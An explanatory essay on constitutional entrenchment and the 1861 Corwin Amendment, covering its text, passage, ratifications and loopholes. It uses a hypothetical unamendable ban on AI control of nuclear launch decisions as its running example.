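# Entrenching limits on AI deployment, and what the Corwin Amendment shows about clauses meant to be permanent

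## What entrenchment is and what an entrenched AI limit would look like

Entrenchment means making a legal rule harder to repeal or amend than the ordinary law of the same system. By default, a legislature can repeal whatever an earlier one enacted by the same kind of vote, so if one parliament bans a practice by 51 votes to 49, the next can lift the ban by 51 to 49. Lawmakers who want a rule to outlast their own majority have to make it harder to repeal, and they usually do so in a constitution. The clearest American attempt to protect a whole subject from later change was the Corwin Amendment of 1861, which would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Anyone who wants a limit on artificial intelligence to survive a later legislature or electorate that opposes it faces much the same problem.

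### Degrees of entrenchment

The simplest device is a supermajority, a vote larger than the bare majority that passes ordinary laws. *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde 2017), a primer for people who draft constitutions, lists three-fifths and two-thirds as the common figures, with a few countries going as high as four-fifths. The outcome can also depend on whether the fraction is of votes cast or of all members. Suppose that in a chamber of 100, 60 members vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The amendment passes if the rule requires two-thirds of votes cast (60 of 80) but fails if it requires two-thirds of all members (67 of 100).

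A supermajority rule protects a provision by giving a minority a veto. Tsebelis (2025), in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, illustrates this with seven legislators whose preferences sit at positions 1 to 7 on a line. If five of the seven must agree, they cannot move a provision that already sits between positions 3 and 5, because at least three of them will object to a shift in either direction. If six must agree, the protected range widens to between 2 and 6. The legislators' positions matter as much as the threshold. A party that holds a supermajority by itself can rewrite what it likes, as the PRI could in Mexico before 1994. An AI limit protected by a two-thirds rule would be safe as long as slightly more than a third of the chamber still wanted it.

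Other devices give voters a say. About 40 percent of constitutions provide for referendums on amendments, and Australia, Denmark, Ireland and Japan hold one for every amendment. Some countries instead make parliament vote twice with a general election in between, so that the public can replace the legislators before the second vote. The Netherlands does this and also requires a two-thirds majority in both houses on the second vote. A waiting period stops amendments that have only brief support, but it is a weaker protection because a majority that stays in office can wait. Estonia, Italy and Jamaica have rules that space out two votes, typically by about three months, and Greece forbids a new amendment for five years after the last one.

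Federations often also require the consent of their states or provinces, and the strictest rule is that all of them must agree. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, an amendment needed the approval of Congress and every state. *Article V* (2022), the chapter on amendment in the US Government Publishing Office's annotated Constitution, describes how attempts to let Congress levy import duties failed under that rule. Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the convention of 1787, blamed the rule for defeating measures that eleven or twelve of the thirteen states had accepted. Canada still requires every provincial legislature to agree before it changes language rights nationwide.

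The strongest form of entrenchment is the unamendable clause, which no vote of any size can lawfully change. Böckenförde counted more than 70 constitutions with at least one. Such clauses protect the republican form of government in France, basic human rights in Germany, and the flag in Turkey. Courts can also impose a ban that isn't in the text, as India's Supreme Court did when it ruled that no amendment may destroy the constitution's "basic structure", the judges' own phrase. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert calls these two types codified and interpretive unamendability in *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* (2023). South Africa's founding values, among them human dignity and universal suffrage, can be amended, but only with three-fourths of the National Assembly, where most of the constitution needs two-thirds.

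### The rule and the clause that protects it

Entrenchment normally requires two provisions, the rule itself and a clause that sets a stricter procedure for changing it. Unless that clause is also protected, a later majority can repeal it by the easier procedure and then change the rule. This is known as two-step repeal.

Tsebelis (2025), in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, gives an example from Israel. Article 6 of the Basic Law on Jerusalem prohibits transferring authority over the city to a foreign body. Since 2018, Article 7 has required the votes of 80 of the 120 members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to change Article 6. But Article 7 itself can be changed with only 61 votes, so a coalition of 61 could first lower the requirement and then amend Article 6.

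Politicians have used this route. Hungary's old constitution required a four-fifths majority to make a new one. After the 2010 election, the Fidesz party held a smaller supermajority, which was enough for an ordinary amendment. It repealed the four-fifths requirement, then introduced its own constitution in 2011. Belgian leaders took a milder step by adding a transitional provision that let the legislature elected in June 2010 skip the intervening election for a listed set of reforms.

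The obvious countermeasure is self-entrenchment, in which a clause protects both itself and another rule from amendment. Article 7 of the Israeli law is self-entrenched, but at a lower level than the rule it protects, which makes the two-step route worth taking.

### Article V, step by step

Article V of the US Constitution divides amendment into proposal and ratification. Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that this means two-thirds of the members present, given a quorum. With every seat filled and everyone voting, that is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. The president has no formal role in the process. Two-thirds of the state legislatures, now 34, can also apply for a convention to propose amendments, which Congress must then call, but no such convention has ever met.

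Three-fourths of the states must then ratify. Congress chooses whether the state legislatures or specially elected state conventions will decide. It has chosen conventions once, in 1933, for the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition. GPO says Congress may have wanted to bypass the temperance lobby, which was still strong in the legislatures.

Three-fourths of 50 is 37.5, so ratification takes 38 states and 13 can block it. The 13 least populous states, from Wyoming up to Nebraska, had 15.1 million residents in July 2025, or 4.4 percent of the country's 341.8 million, according to Census Bureau estimates reproduced by AGC, a construction trade association. Justice Antonin Scalia calculated that less than 2 percent of the population could stop an amendment, according to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*. He presumably counted only bare majorities within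 the smallest states, which would be about 2.2 percent of the population on current figures. Both percentages are extremes, since Vermont and Hawaii rarely vote with Wyoming and the Dakotas. The threshold can also work against large populations that want to keep a rule, because the 12 biggest states hold about 59 percent of Americans and could all refuse an amendment without stopping it.

Article V also contains two express limits on amendments. The first, which expired in 1808, protected two clauses of Article I, Section 9 from amendment. One clause kept Congress from banning the importation of enslaved people before that year, and the other restricted direct taxes. John Rutledge of South Carolina and other southern delegates had objected to letting these clauses be amended, and the convention added the temporary limit to preserve its compromise on slavery. The second limit, which is still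 in force, prevents any amendment from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Roger Sherman of Connecticut had feared that three-fourths of the states might combine to take away the small states' representation or abolish those states.

The slave-trade limit had an expiry date, and the Senate limit gives way if the affected state agrees, so neither is a permanent flat ban. Because neither provision expressly forbids its own repeal, scholars have debated whether a two-step repeal could remove the Senate guarantee. GPO's view is that this would still violate the provision's plain words.

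### How hard the US Constitution is to amend

Rankings of how hard constitutions are to amend mostly put the American one near the top but not always first, though Americans often call it the hardest in the world. Albert's *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* collects several of these rankings. Donald Lutz compared 32 national constitutions and placed the American one highest. Astrid Lorenz compared 39 and put Belgium's first, with those of the United States and Bolivia tied behind it.

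Tsebelis has built a newer index covering 103 democracies. It adds up the share of votes that each required body must reach, adjusts for how differently the parties divide the two legislative chambers, and adds or subtracts 0.01 for lesser features such as an alternative route. The United States scores 1.489, against an average of 0.89. Its score is 2/3 for the House, plus 2/3 × 0.123 for the difference between House and Senate, plus 3/4 for the states, less a net 0.01. In Tsebelis (2025), *Appendix II*, only Denmark (1.51) and Liberia (1.49) score higher. Gaps that small mean little because the minor adjustments are a matter of convention, but the United States is far above the average.

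An index of this kind measures the amendment rules but not what the people voting under them want. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, doubt that the rules explain much. They found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it amended its previous constitution, predicts change better than the amendment rule does. Tsebelis gives the rules more weight, but also holds that an easy procedure permits amendment without causing it. On that view, a constitution could be easy to amend and still go unamended.

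The American record fits a mixed explanation. Of roughly 12,000 attempts to amend the Constitution, 27 have succeeded, about 0.2 percent. Congress sent only 33 proposals to the states. Since the states approved most of those, *Why Amendment Difficulty Matters* (2023) identifies the two-thirds vote in Congress as the main obstacle. But Congress has little reason to send out proposals it expects the states to reject, so the ratification requirement probably stops some amendments before Congress proposes them. Still, an amendment against flag burning failed by a single vote in the Senate even though, as Tsebelis reports, every state had signaled that it would ratify.

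The difficulty of amending the Constitution has also varied a good deal while the thresholds stayed the same. Between 1913 and 1920 the country adopted four amendments, and some members of Congress responded by trying to make Article V stricter. The most recent amendment dates from 1992. Albert calls the present condition "constructive unamendability", meaning that the text allows amendment but partisan division, federalism and long disuse make it impossible in practice. Albert expects this condition to end eventually but doesn't guess when. Supporters of an AI limit would have to get it through the same difficult process that would later protect it from repeal. To do so they would need a favorable moment, and their opponents might later get one as well.

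### One AI limit in four legal forms

A deployment limit is a rule that forbids or restricts a use of AI systems, such as a ban on letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The term does not cover rules about how systems are built, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use to train a model.

The nuclear ban is a convenient example because its content can stay fixed while its legal form changes. From here on, the example of the strongest form is a test clause: "No amendment shall authorize Congress to let an AI system decide on nuclear use." The clause is invented, and its wording is modeled on the Corwin Amendment.

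| Form of the limit | Who can reverse it | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | The agency that issued it, or Congress | Usually a public notice, a comment period and reasons that can stand up in court; no vote in Congress |
| Statute | Congress and the president | A majority of each house and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house over a veto |
| Constitutional amendment | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of each house, or a convention that 34 states request; then 38 states |
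| Unamendable clause (the test clause) | On its face, nobody | No vote is enough, unless two-step repeal works |

The table somewhat overstates the protection an agency rule would give here, because federal law exempts military functions from the notice-and-comment procedure. The official responsible for a Pentagon directive on nuclear use could therefore revoke it with a signature. The table also understates the protection a statute would give. Under the Senate's current rules, ending debate on a bill generally takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can keep the old law in place. But the Senate could remove this extra protection by changing its rules.

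A ban becomes much harder to repeal when it is a constitutional amendment. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can stop Congress from proposing a repeal, and 13 states can block one by refusing to ratify it, however it was proposed. A president and a congressional majority elected on a promise to lift the ban could not repeal it by themselves.

The test clause differs in kind from the other three. It applies to future amendments and, taken literally, prohibits nothing that Congress can already do. To work as intended, it needs a plain ban beside it or a settled understanding that Congress has no such power to begin with. The clause also doesn't cover its own repeal, so opponents could try the Israeli route, with one amendment to repeal the test clause and another to authorize what it had forbidden. Each would need two-thirds of Congress (or a convention) and 38 states.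 Those thresholds are very hard to meet, but any coalition that can meet them once is probably close to being able to meet them twice.

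## The Corwin Amendment: its text, its passage and the gaps in its wording

The test clause is modeled on the Corwin Amendment, a single 44-word sentence that Congress sent to the states in March 1861, hoping to reassure the slave states that had not yet left the Union. Its wording is narrower than a permanent guarantee of slavery, though people often describe it as one. It would have left open most of the routes by which slavery ended over the next five years.

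### The text, phrase by phrase

The sentence opens with the words "No amendment shall be made to the Constitution", so it restricts future amendments and not ordinary laws. It forbids any amendment "which will authorize or give to Congress the power" to do certain things. The clause therefore stops Congress from gaining a power that the drafters assumed it lacked, without taking away any power it already had.

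The text forbids any amendment that would give Congress the power "to abolish or interfere" with slavery in the states. "Interfere" is much broader than "abolish" and would presumably cover lesser measures, such as a federal limit on the sale of enslaved people. The words "within any State" limit the protection to the states, leaving out the territories and the District of Columbia. The text protects each state's "domestic institutions", a common euphemism for slavery at the time, "including that of persons held to labor or service". The framers of 1787 had used similar language in the clause on people who escaped from slavery. Representative David Kilgore, an Indiana Republican, praised the resolution for keeping the words "slave" and "slavery" out of the Constitution, as the legal scholar Bryant recounts in *Stopping Time*.

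Because the clause ends with "by the laws of said State", it protects slavery in a state only as long as that state's own laws maintain it.

### How the draft changed

Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860 without a vote in ten southern states. South Carolina seceded on December 20, and six more states followed by February. Eight slave states stayed in the Union for the time being and waited to see what Congress would offer. Each house set up a committee to look for a compromise. The best-known plan, from Senator John Crittenden of Kentucky, would have guaranteed slavery in all territory south of a line running to the Pacific and made that guarantee unamendable. Republicans had campaigned on keeping slavery out of the territories and would not accept the plan. A promise about slavery in the existing states was much easier for them to make.

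Senator William Seward of New York, soon to be Lincoln's secretary of state, wrote the wording that Congress eventually adopted, and he proposed it to the Senate committee in December. In the House, Charles Francis Adams of Massachusetts sponsored a different text. It referred to enslaved people by citing the Constitution's phrase "all other persons", from the clause that counted three-fifths of them for representation. Under Adams's text, no free state could originate an amendment "having for its object any interference within the States" with the relation between those persons and the states' citizens, and any such amendment would need the consent of every state.

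On February 27 the House replaced this text with Seward's, by 120 votes to 60 according to *Diary of Charles Francis Adams, 1861*. Thomas Corwin of Ohio, who chaired the House committee and gave the amendment its name, did not explain the change. Bryant finds that the House treated it as purely stylistic, but the two drafts work differently. Adams's was a unanimity rule, like the one in the Articles of Confederation, and it applied to any amendment aimed at slavery in the states, no matter whom the amendment empowered. Seward's is stricter, because it has no exception for unanimous consent. It is also narrower, because it applies only to amendments that give power to Congress, and this limit is the largest gap in the Corwin Amendment.

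### The votes in Congress

The House then voted 123 to 71 for the resolution, seven votes short of two-thirds. Kilgore moved to reconsider and to adjourn. The next day the motion to reconsider passed 128 to 65. This was one vote short of two-thirds, but the Speaker ruled that a simple majority was enough. The resolution then passed 133 to 65, one vote more than it needed.

The Senate debated the amendment through the weekend before Lincoln's inauguration. The American Annual Cyclopaedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861* records that senators first rejected several substitutes, including Crittenden's plan (14 to 25) and the proposals of a peace conference held in Washington (3 to 34). The resolution then received 24 votes to 12, and the presiding officer ruled that this was two-thirds. Official documents date the vote to March 2 or March 3, but it took place before dawn on Monday, March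 4, the day of the inauguration.

One more vote against the amendment would have defeated it. Thirty-nine senators had voted on Crittenden's plan that night and only 36 voted on Corwin's, so absences probably decided the outcome. The 24 votes in favor represented little more than a third of the Senate's 68 seats, many of which southerners had already vacated. James Buchanan, the outgoing president, signed the resolution, although Article V did not require his signature.

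All 12 votes against came from Republicans. Lyman Trumbull of Illinois agreed that Congress had no power over slavery in the states but refused to support the amendment, saying "no human being shall ever be made a slave by my vote." Several southern Democrats attacked it in debate and then voted for it. James Mason of Virginia called it a bread pill, meaning a placebo, because it did nothing about the territories. Bryant suspects that some of these Democrats were bargaining for more and that none could explain to their voters why they had opposed protecting slavery.

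### Lincoln's position

In his inaugural address, Lincoln said he had not seen the amendment but understood that it would keep the federal government from ever interfering with the domestic institutions of the states. He considered this already "implied constitutional law" and had "no objection to its being made express, and irrevocable." His paraphrase is broader than the text, because a rule that the federal government shall never interfere would bind the president and the courts as well as Congress, while the amendment only restricts what later amendments may give to Congress.

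The extent of Lincoln's involvement before that day is less certain. Lupton, in *Abraham Lincoln and the Corwin Amendment*, holds that Seward's resolution was not among the compromise proposals Lincoln had sent to Washington through Thurlow Weed, a New York ally. The historian Daniel Crofts concluded in *Lincoln and the Politics of Slavery* (2016) that Lincoln gave it at least tacit approval and helped find Republican votes for it in late February. Philip Magness, who reviewed the book for Reviews in History, finds this persuasive, though the evidence for the vote-gathering is mostly indirect: scattered reports of private meetings and a pattern in the jobs that went to allies of Maine's congressmen. Magness also points to a statement Lincoln drafted in December 1860, in which he affirmed each state's control over its own institutions but added that he did "not desire any amendment of the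 Constitution."

On March 16 Lincoln sent the proposed amendment to all the governors, including those of the seceded states, with a form letter that neither endorsed nor opposed it.

### A power that both parties thought Congress lacked

No senator in the debate suggested that Congress could abolish slavery in the states. They usually argued that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, that power over slavery isn't one of them, and that the Tenth Amendment reserves all other powers to the states or the people. Benjamin Wade, an antislavery Republican from Ohio, called this a "double guarantee". The House had adopted a report reaching the same conclusion as early as 1790. Adams noted in his diary that the amendment expressed no more than the House had already declared by resolution more than once that session.

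A minority outside Congress disagreed. Some abolitionists argued that the Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government to every state obliged Congress to end slavery. Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states was another possible basis for acting against slavery, or at least for controlling the interstate slave trade. In separate opinions in a related 1841 case, Chief Justice Taney and Justice McLean wrote that Congress could not regulate even that trade, while Justice Baldwin wrote that it could. The Supreme Court did not decide the point.

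So the amendment would have frozen what leading politicians took to be existing law. Representative Benjamin Stanton of Ohio explained to fellow Republicans that the South wanted protection against a future in which there might be enough free states to amend the Constitution on their own.

How soon an amendment abolishing slavery could be ratified depended on secession. Of the 34 states in early 1861, 15 were slave states, and 9 were enough to block an amendment. If all 15 had stayed in the Union and voted together, they could have blocked abolition until there were 60 states. If the seven that had seceded no longer counted, only eight slave states were left, and 24 free states could ratify an amendment over their opposition. There were already 19 free states. The ordinary three-fourths rule therefore protected slavery very strongly as long as the slave states remained, and they gave up much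 of that protection by leaving.

The amendment also had some value as a signal. Stephen Douglas of Illinois, who led the case for it in the Senate, argued that ratification by three-fourths of the states would prove that the North was not hostile to slavery where it existed. After the first vote in the House failed, Adams thought that such a vehement refusal implied that some members wanted to keep open a chance of interfering with slavery later.

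### Which states ratified it, and why it is still pending

Older accounts list three ratifying states. Bryant and *Rescission of Maryland's Ratification of the Corwin Amendment* (2014), by Maryland's Department of Legislative Services, both name Ohio, Maryland and, with some doubt, Illinois. The better count is five, which adds Kentucky and Rhode Island. States Newsroom's *Rhode Island backed a pro-slavery amendment 165 years ago* (2026) reports that a State House publicist found Rhode Island's ratification in February 2026 while searching the archives for something else.

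| State | Legislature ratified | Legislature rescinded |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | April 4, 1861 | Not rescinded |
| Ohio | May 13, 1861 | March 31, 1864 |
| Rhode Island | May 31, 1861 | June 2026 |
| Maryland | January 10, 1862 | April 2014 |
| Illinois | June 2, 1863 (date in force) | April 2022 |

The doubt about Illinois arose because a state constitutional convention voted to ratify in February 1862, although Congress had sent the amendment to state legislatures. The legislature later ratified the amendment itself, as it acknowledged when it rescinded that ratification, so the validity of the convention's vote no longer matters. A sixth ratification, also from February 1862, is harder to classify because it came from the Unionist government of Virginia, which mostly represented the counties that became West Virginia. West Virginia did not ratify the amendment after becoming a state.

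Only Kentucky ratified the amendment before the war began at Fort Sumter on April 12, 1861. Illinois ratified it five months after the Emancipation Proclamation. The amendment never came near the 26 ratifications it then needed.

The Corwin Amendment is still formally pending because Congress set no deadline. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Repealing Rhode Island's Ratification of the Corwin Amendment* (2026) cites the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1789 and the states finished ratifying in 1992. Senator Henry Anthony of Rhode Island tried in 1864 to have Congress withdraw the Corwin Amendment, but the Senate never voted on his proposal. Whether a state can withdraw a ratification is unsettled. Ohio also tried to withdraw its ratification of the Fourteenth Amendment, but Congress counted it anyway in 1868. The Corwin Amendment now needs 38 ratifications. It has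 five if states cannot withdraw them, and one undisputed ratification if they can.

Ratification today would not bring slavery back, because the clause restricts amendments that "shall be made", and the states adopted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, in 1865. The clause might still hinder future amendments that give Congress power over other "domestic institutions" of the states, depending on how courts interpreted that phrase.

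### What the wording leaves open

**Power for someone other than Congress.** The clause forbids only amendments that empower Congress. Albert (2013), in *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment*, imagines one amendment that lets the president abolish slavery and another that lets the people do it by referendum. Both would comply with the text. A court that cared more about purpose might reject them, since slaveholders in 1861 would have felt little safer if the president held that power instead of Congress. But the drafters replaced Adams's broader wording, which supports the literal reading. The test clause has the same weakness. It would not block an amendment allowing the president to hand the nuclear decision to an AI system, because that amendment would give Congress no power.

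**New interpretations of existing powers.** The clause applies only to amendments, so it does not stop Congress or the courts from finding a power over slavery in the existing Constitution. Bryant observes that the modern interpretation of the commerce power would be broad enough to provide one. In 1964 the Supreme Court relied on that power to uphold a federal ban on racial discrimination in a local restaurant. War powers were another possible source, and a more immediate one in 1861.

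A judge could still reasonably treat the clause as confirmation that Congress lacks the power, since a ban on giving Congress a power makes little sense if Congress already has it. In 1861 the stated views of both parties would have supported that inference. It would be much weaker for the test clause, because the Constitution already lets Congress raise armies and make rules for the armed forces, and nobody has established that these powers exclude allowing an AI system to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

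**Places outside the states.** The phrase "within any State" leaves out the District of Columbia, which Congress governs directly, and the territories, which the parties were fighting over. It also leaves unclear whether the amendment covers the movement of enslaved people between states. Crittenden's plan had dealt with all three. The test clause has no geographical limit, but its subject is just as narrow. It covers only nuclear weapons, so it would permit an amendment on AI control of any other weapon, including those that may be more actively disputed.

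**Action by the states themselves.** The clause protects slavery from Congress but leaves each state free to end it. This suited the drafters, who wanted to keep the decision with the states. Magness thinks it probably preserved Lincoln's preferred route, in which states would abolish slavery gradually and compensate slaveholders. In the test clause, the equivalent freedom works against the purpose, because the clause restrains amendments about Congress but leaves the president and the armed forces, who control the weapons, free to use whatever authority they already have.

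The Corwin Amendment does not define "domestic institutions," and the word "including" makes slavery one example among others. Owen Lovejoy, an abolitionist representative from Illinois, asked whether the phrase also protected polygamy. Read broadly, the amendment could have barred the part of the Fourteenth Amendment that lets Congress enforce equal protection against the states. A Texas legislator introduced a resolution to ratify the Corwin Amendment in 1963, probably in reaction to federal desegregation, which suggests that at least one person saw a use for it beyond protecting slavery. The test clause does not define "AI system" or "decide" either. "Decide" may be the harder word to define, because a human who approves a machine's recommendation in two minutes has decided only in a limited sense.

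The clause also does not forbid its own repeal, as Albert points out, so one amendment could repeal it and a second could then make the change it had barred. Senators also disputed whether one amendment can bind later ones.

### The Thirteenth Amendment as a test of the wording

Suppose that the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment in 1861, that Congress had still proposed the abolition amendment that became law in 1865, and that a court treated the Corwin clause as binding and applied it word by word.

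Section 1 of the abolition amendment provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime, "shall exist within the United States". This is self-executing, meaning that it takes legal effect without any further law. From the day of ratification, no state law could keep a person in slavery, and a court could order the release of anyone still enslaved. Section 1 abolishes slavery directly and does not mention Congress, so on a literal reading it does not "authorize or give to Congress" any power.

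A defender of slavery would have had a good answer in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). The Supreme Court held that Congress could pass laws to enforce the Constitution's clause on the return of people who escaped from slavery, even though the clause does not expressly give Congress that power. By the same logic, a constitutional ban on slavery would imply a power for Congress to enforce it. Section 1 would then give Congress power, and the Corwin clause would forbid section 1. An abolitionist could respond that *Prigg* was wrong, or that section 1 stands as long as Congress never uses the implied power. The literal reading still fits the text slightly better, but the Court of the early 1860s, with Taney as chief justice, might well have preferred the reading based on *Prigg*.

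Section 2 of the Thirteenth Amendment is harder to reconcile with the Corwin Amendment than Section 1, because it expressly gives Congress power over slavery within the states: "Congress shall have power to enforce this article by appropriate legislation." The best defense is that Section 1 takes effect first and cancels every state law that holds people in slavery. After that, nobody is held to labor "by the laws of said State", so Congress would be enforcing a constitutional ban and not interfering with a protected institution. The argument is clever but circular, because it uses the forbidden amendment to remove what the Corwin Amendment protects.

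If section 2 of the Thirteenth Amendment is invalid under the Corwin clause, section 1 may be invalid too. The clause provides that no amendment of the forbidden kind "shall be made", which seems to rule out the whole amendment and not only the offending sentence. Careful abolitionists would therefore have proposed section 1 alone and left enforcement to the courts and the president. This would not have helped them under Adams's earlier draft, because the object of section 1 is plainly to interfere with slavery.

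Opponents of the test clause could use the same technique by proposing an amendment that says an AI system may decide on nuclear use if the president is dead or out of contact, and that does not mention the powers of Congress. The president and the armed forces could then carry out the amendment.

### How slavery ended

Slavery ended in stages, and few of the steps depended on a new power for Congress.

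| Step | Who acted | Would the Corwin wording have barred it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition in the District of Columbia and the territories, 1862 | Congress | No, because neither is "within any State" |
| Emancipation Proclamation, 1863 | The president, under war powers | Not expressly |
| Abolition in Maryland (1864), Missouri and Tennessee (1865) | The states | No |
| Thirteenth Amendment, section 1, 1865 | Congress and the states | Probably not, if read literally |
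| Thirteenth Amendment, section 2, 1865 | Congress and the states | Yes |

Maryland took both positions within three years, ratifying the Corwin Amendment in January 1862 and abolishing slavery in its own constitution in 1864.

The Proclamation is the least certain entry in the table. Lincoln issued it as commander in chief, and the Corwin clause restricts neither the president nor the use of existing powers. But Magness thinks a ratified Corwin Amendment could have severely weakened the Proclamation in a later court case. A judge could have cited the amendment as evidence that no part of the federal government could interfere with slavery in the states, which is how Lincoln had paraphrased it in 1861.

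Lincoln's side worried about the Proclamation's legal standing even without that obstacle. The Republican politician James G. Blaine recalled that abolition in most of the Confederacy depended on the Proclamation's validity (reprinted in *Thirteenth Amendment*, Abraham Lincoln's Classroom). The Proclamation also did not apply to the slave states that had stayed in the Union. Two of them, Kentucky and Delaware, kept slavery until the Thirteenth Amendment ended it in December 1865. The Corwin clause might have made a real difference there if a court had read it to forbid section 1 of the Thirteenth Amendment.

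The war matters as much as the wording here. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom records that the Senate passed the Thirteenth Amendment by 38 votes to 6 in April 1864, when most southern seats were empty. Eight of the 27 states that completed the amendment's ratification were former Confederate states with new governments after the Confederacy's defeat. In peacetime there would have been no Emancipation Proclamation, and the 15 slave states could have blocked any amendment by refusing to ratify it. Opponents of slavery would then have had few ways to use the gaps in the Corwin text.

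In an emergency, a president could get around the test clause in a similar way. If a nuclear attack seemed minutes away, the president might claim authority as commander in chief to let an AI system order the response, and the clause would not forbid it. Lincoln claimed the same authority to free people whom state law held in slavery.

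## Can an amendment forbid later amendments?

Better drafting could have closed most of the gaps in the Corwin Amendment's wording, but a harder problem would have remained, because the states that can ratify an amendment can presumably also ratify its repeal. Senators argued about this in March 1861, before voting on the resolution. No American court has had to settle it.

### What the senators argued in 1861

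William Bigler, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said that the resolution was "nothing but a mere declaration", since the new article could still be changed like any other part of the Constitution. Stephen Douglas disagreed, saying that the amendment was unalterable by its own terms and that no number of states "short of a unanimous vote" could ever interfere with slavery in the states. The exception for a unanimous vote came from Adams's discarded draft and was not in the clause before the Senate.

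James Mason of Virginia challenged Douglas to name an authority. Linder's *What in the Constitution Cannot Be Amended?* reprints part of the exchange. Douglas pointed to the rule in Article V that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and said that the Corwin clause would be "just as sacred". Mason answered, "Just precisely; not more so." He argued that the power that makes a constitution can also unmake it, and that three-fourths of the states held that power under the existing Constitution. They could therefore repeal the Corwin clause and, by the same reasoning, the Senate rule.

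Benjamin Wade of Ohio reached the same conclusion by comparing amendments with statutes. Congress cannot pass a law that a later Congress cannot repeal, "because they all sit with equal powers", and Wade thought that one constitutional convention likewise could not bind the next.

George Pugh, also of Ohio, complained that the resolution should have declared itself exempt from amendment. This was partly a maneuver, since the House had adjourned and any change to the text would have prevented the resolution from passing. Bryant also thinks that the declaration would have made no difference. If Article V lets one generation bar the next from passing amendments on a subject, the Corwin text already did so, and if Article V does not, an extra sentence would not have helped. Linder agrees that the clause implied a ban on its own repeal.

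James Simmons of Rhode Island argued instead that the clause would work as a promise, because states that had ratified it seriously would not later "deal in bad faith". Even Mason allowed that it would have some moral force. Congress has never proposed to reduce a state's vote in the Senate, which Bryant sees as slight support for Simmons.

Opposite supermajorities can form within 14 years, as they did when the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Several prominent supporters of repeal, including the lawyer Clarence Darrow and the journalist Walter Lippmann, at first thought that repealing a recent amendment was constitutionally impossible, and they urged the public to nullify Prohibition instead. A committee of lawyers had to talk people out of this belief. The Eighteenth Amendment did not claim to be permanent, so a clause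 that did might discourage its opponents for longer, whether or not it had legal force.

### Bryant's argument that a later amendment would win

Bryant agrees with Mason and Wade that a later amendment could have overridden the Corwin Amendment, but builds the case more carefully. It has three premises:

1. People who amend the Constitution under Article V have only the power that Article V gives them.
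2. Article V gives them no power to close a subject to later amendment.
3. Each later Congress and set of ratifying states has the same power as the earlier ones, and so can undo what they did.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. The Congress of 1861 claimed authority only under Article V. It followed Article V's procedure and relied on it to make its proposal law, so it also had to accept any limits that Article V imposed.

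The second premise is more doubtful. Article V does not mention unamendable amendments, and its one permanent exception protects each state's equal vote in the Senate. Lawyers often infer from a listed exception that there are no others. On that reading, Article V would permit an unamendable amendment. Bryant replies that the founders saw no need to write down a principle they knew from Britain and took for granted, that one Parliament cannot bind the next.

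That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Linder, who reaches the same conclusion, thinks most delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention would have voted to prohibit unamendable amendments if anyone had proposed it. But Linder also thinks the question may never have occurred to most of them, and so relies more on the consequences of permanent clauses. The Virginia delegate George Mason wanted a regular way to amend the Constitution because the alternative was "to trust to chance and violence", and a permanent clause brings that danger back. Linder adds that such clauses are most likely to pass when emotions are high and divisions deep, because that is when supporters most fear an early repeal. An AI limit adopted just after a disaster would fit this description well.

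The third premise, Wade's point about equal powers, concerns the role of the amending bodies, not the size of their majorities. An amendment that all 50 states ratify has the same legal standing as one that 38 ratify, and 38 states can repeal either.

### The Senate rule and the Convention of 1787

The equal-suffrage clause, the part of Article V that protects each state's equal vote in the Senate, is the obvious test of this argument. If later bodies can always undo the work of earlier ones, that clause should not bind anyone either. Mason accepted that conclusion. But most lawyers treat the clause as binding, and the Supreme Court called it "permanent and unalterable" in *Dodge v. Woolsey* (1855), although the decision did not depend on that point. Sachs, in *Restoring Conventions, One Amendment at a Time*, writes that Americans could use Article V to set up a monarchy or to make the country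 a province of Canada, but not to take away a state's equal vote without its consent.

Bryant objects that Mason's reasoning also proves too much. If the makers of the Constitution could not bind later generations on the Senate, it is hard to see how they could bind those generations to Article V's procedures. If they could not, a bare majority of voters could change the Constitution by referendum.

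Bryant's solution is to distinguish the amending power, which changes a constitution by the procedure it lays down, from constituent power, which makes a new constitution and does not depend on the old one's rules. The delegates of 1787 used constituent power. Congress had authorized them only to propose revisions to the Articles of Confederation, and every state would have had to approve those revisions. Instead, they wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. James Wilson of Pennsylvania defended this by appealing to "the original powers of Society". Bryant argues that because the delegates were openly acting outside existing law, they could limit every later use of Article V. The Congress of 1861 wanted to set the same kind of limit but claimed only the authority of an ordinary amendment.

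James Madison's conduct gives this distinction some support. In 1789 Virginia asked the first Congress to call a convention to propose amendments. Madison replied that Congress could not deliberate on the request until two-thirds of the states had applied, as Article V requires. Two years earlier he had helped set aside the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation.

The Convention had also considered a limit similar to the Corwin Amendment. Roger Sherman moved that no amendment should affect a state's "internal police", meaning its domestic government, without that state's consent. The delegates rejected this by eight states to three, after Madison warned that states would next demand the same protection for their boundaries and exports. The people who held constituent power therefore chose not to include such a limit, though this doesn't prove that a later amendment could not add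 one.

Bryant argues that the founders' lawbreaking could make a clause more durable because they admitted what they were doing, asked the public to approve it and won that approval. Anyone who wants the same authority today would at least have to disclaim the existing Constitution openly. Even then, the clause would last only as long as the constitution that contains it, because later generations have constituent power too. On this account, an AI limit could become unamendable only as part of a new constitution.

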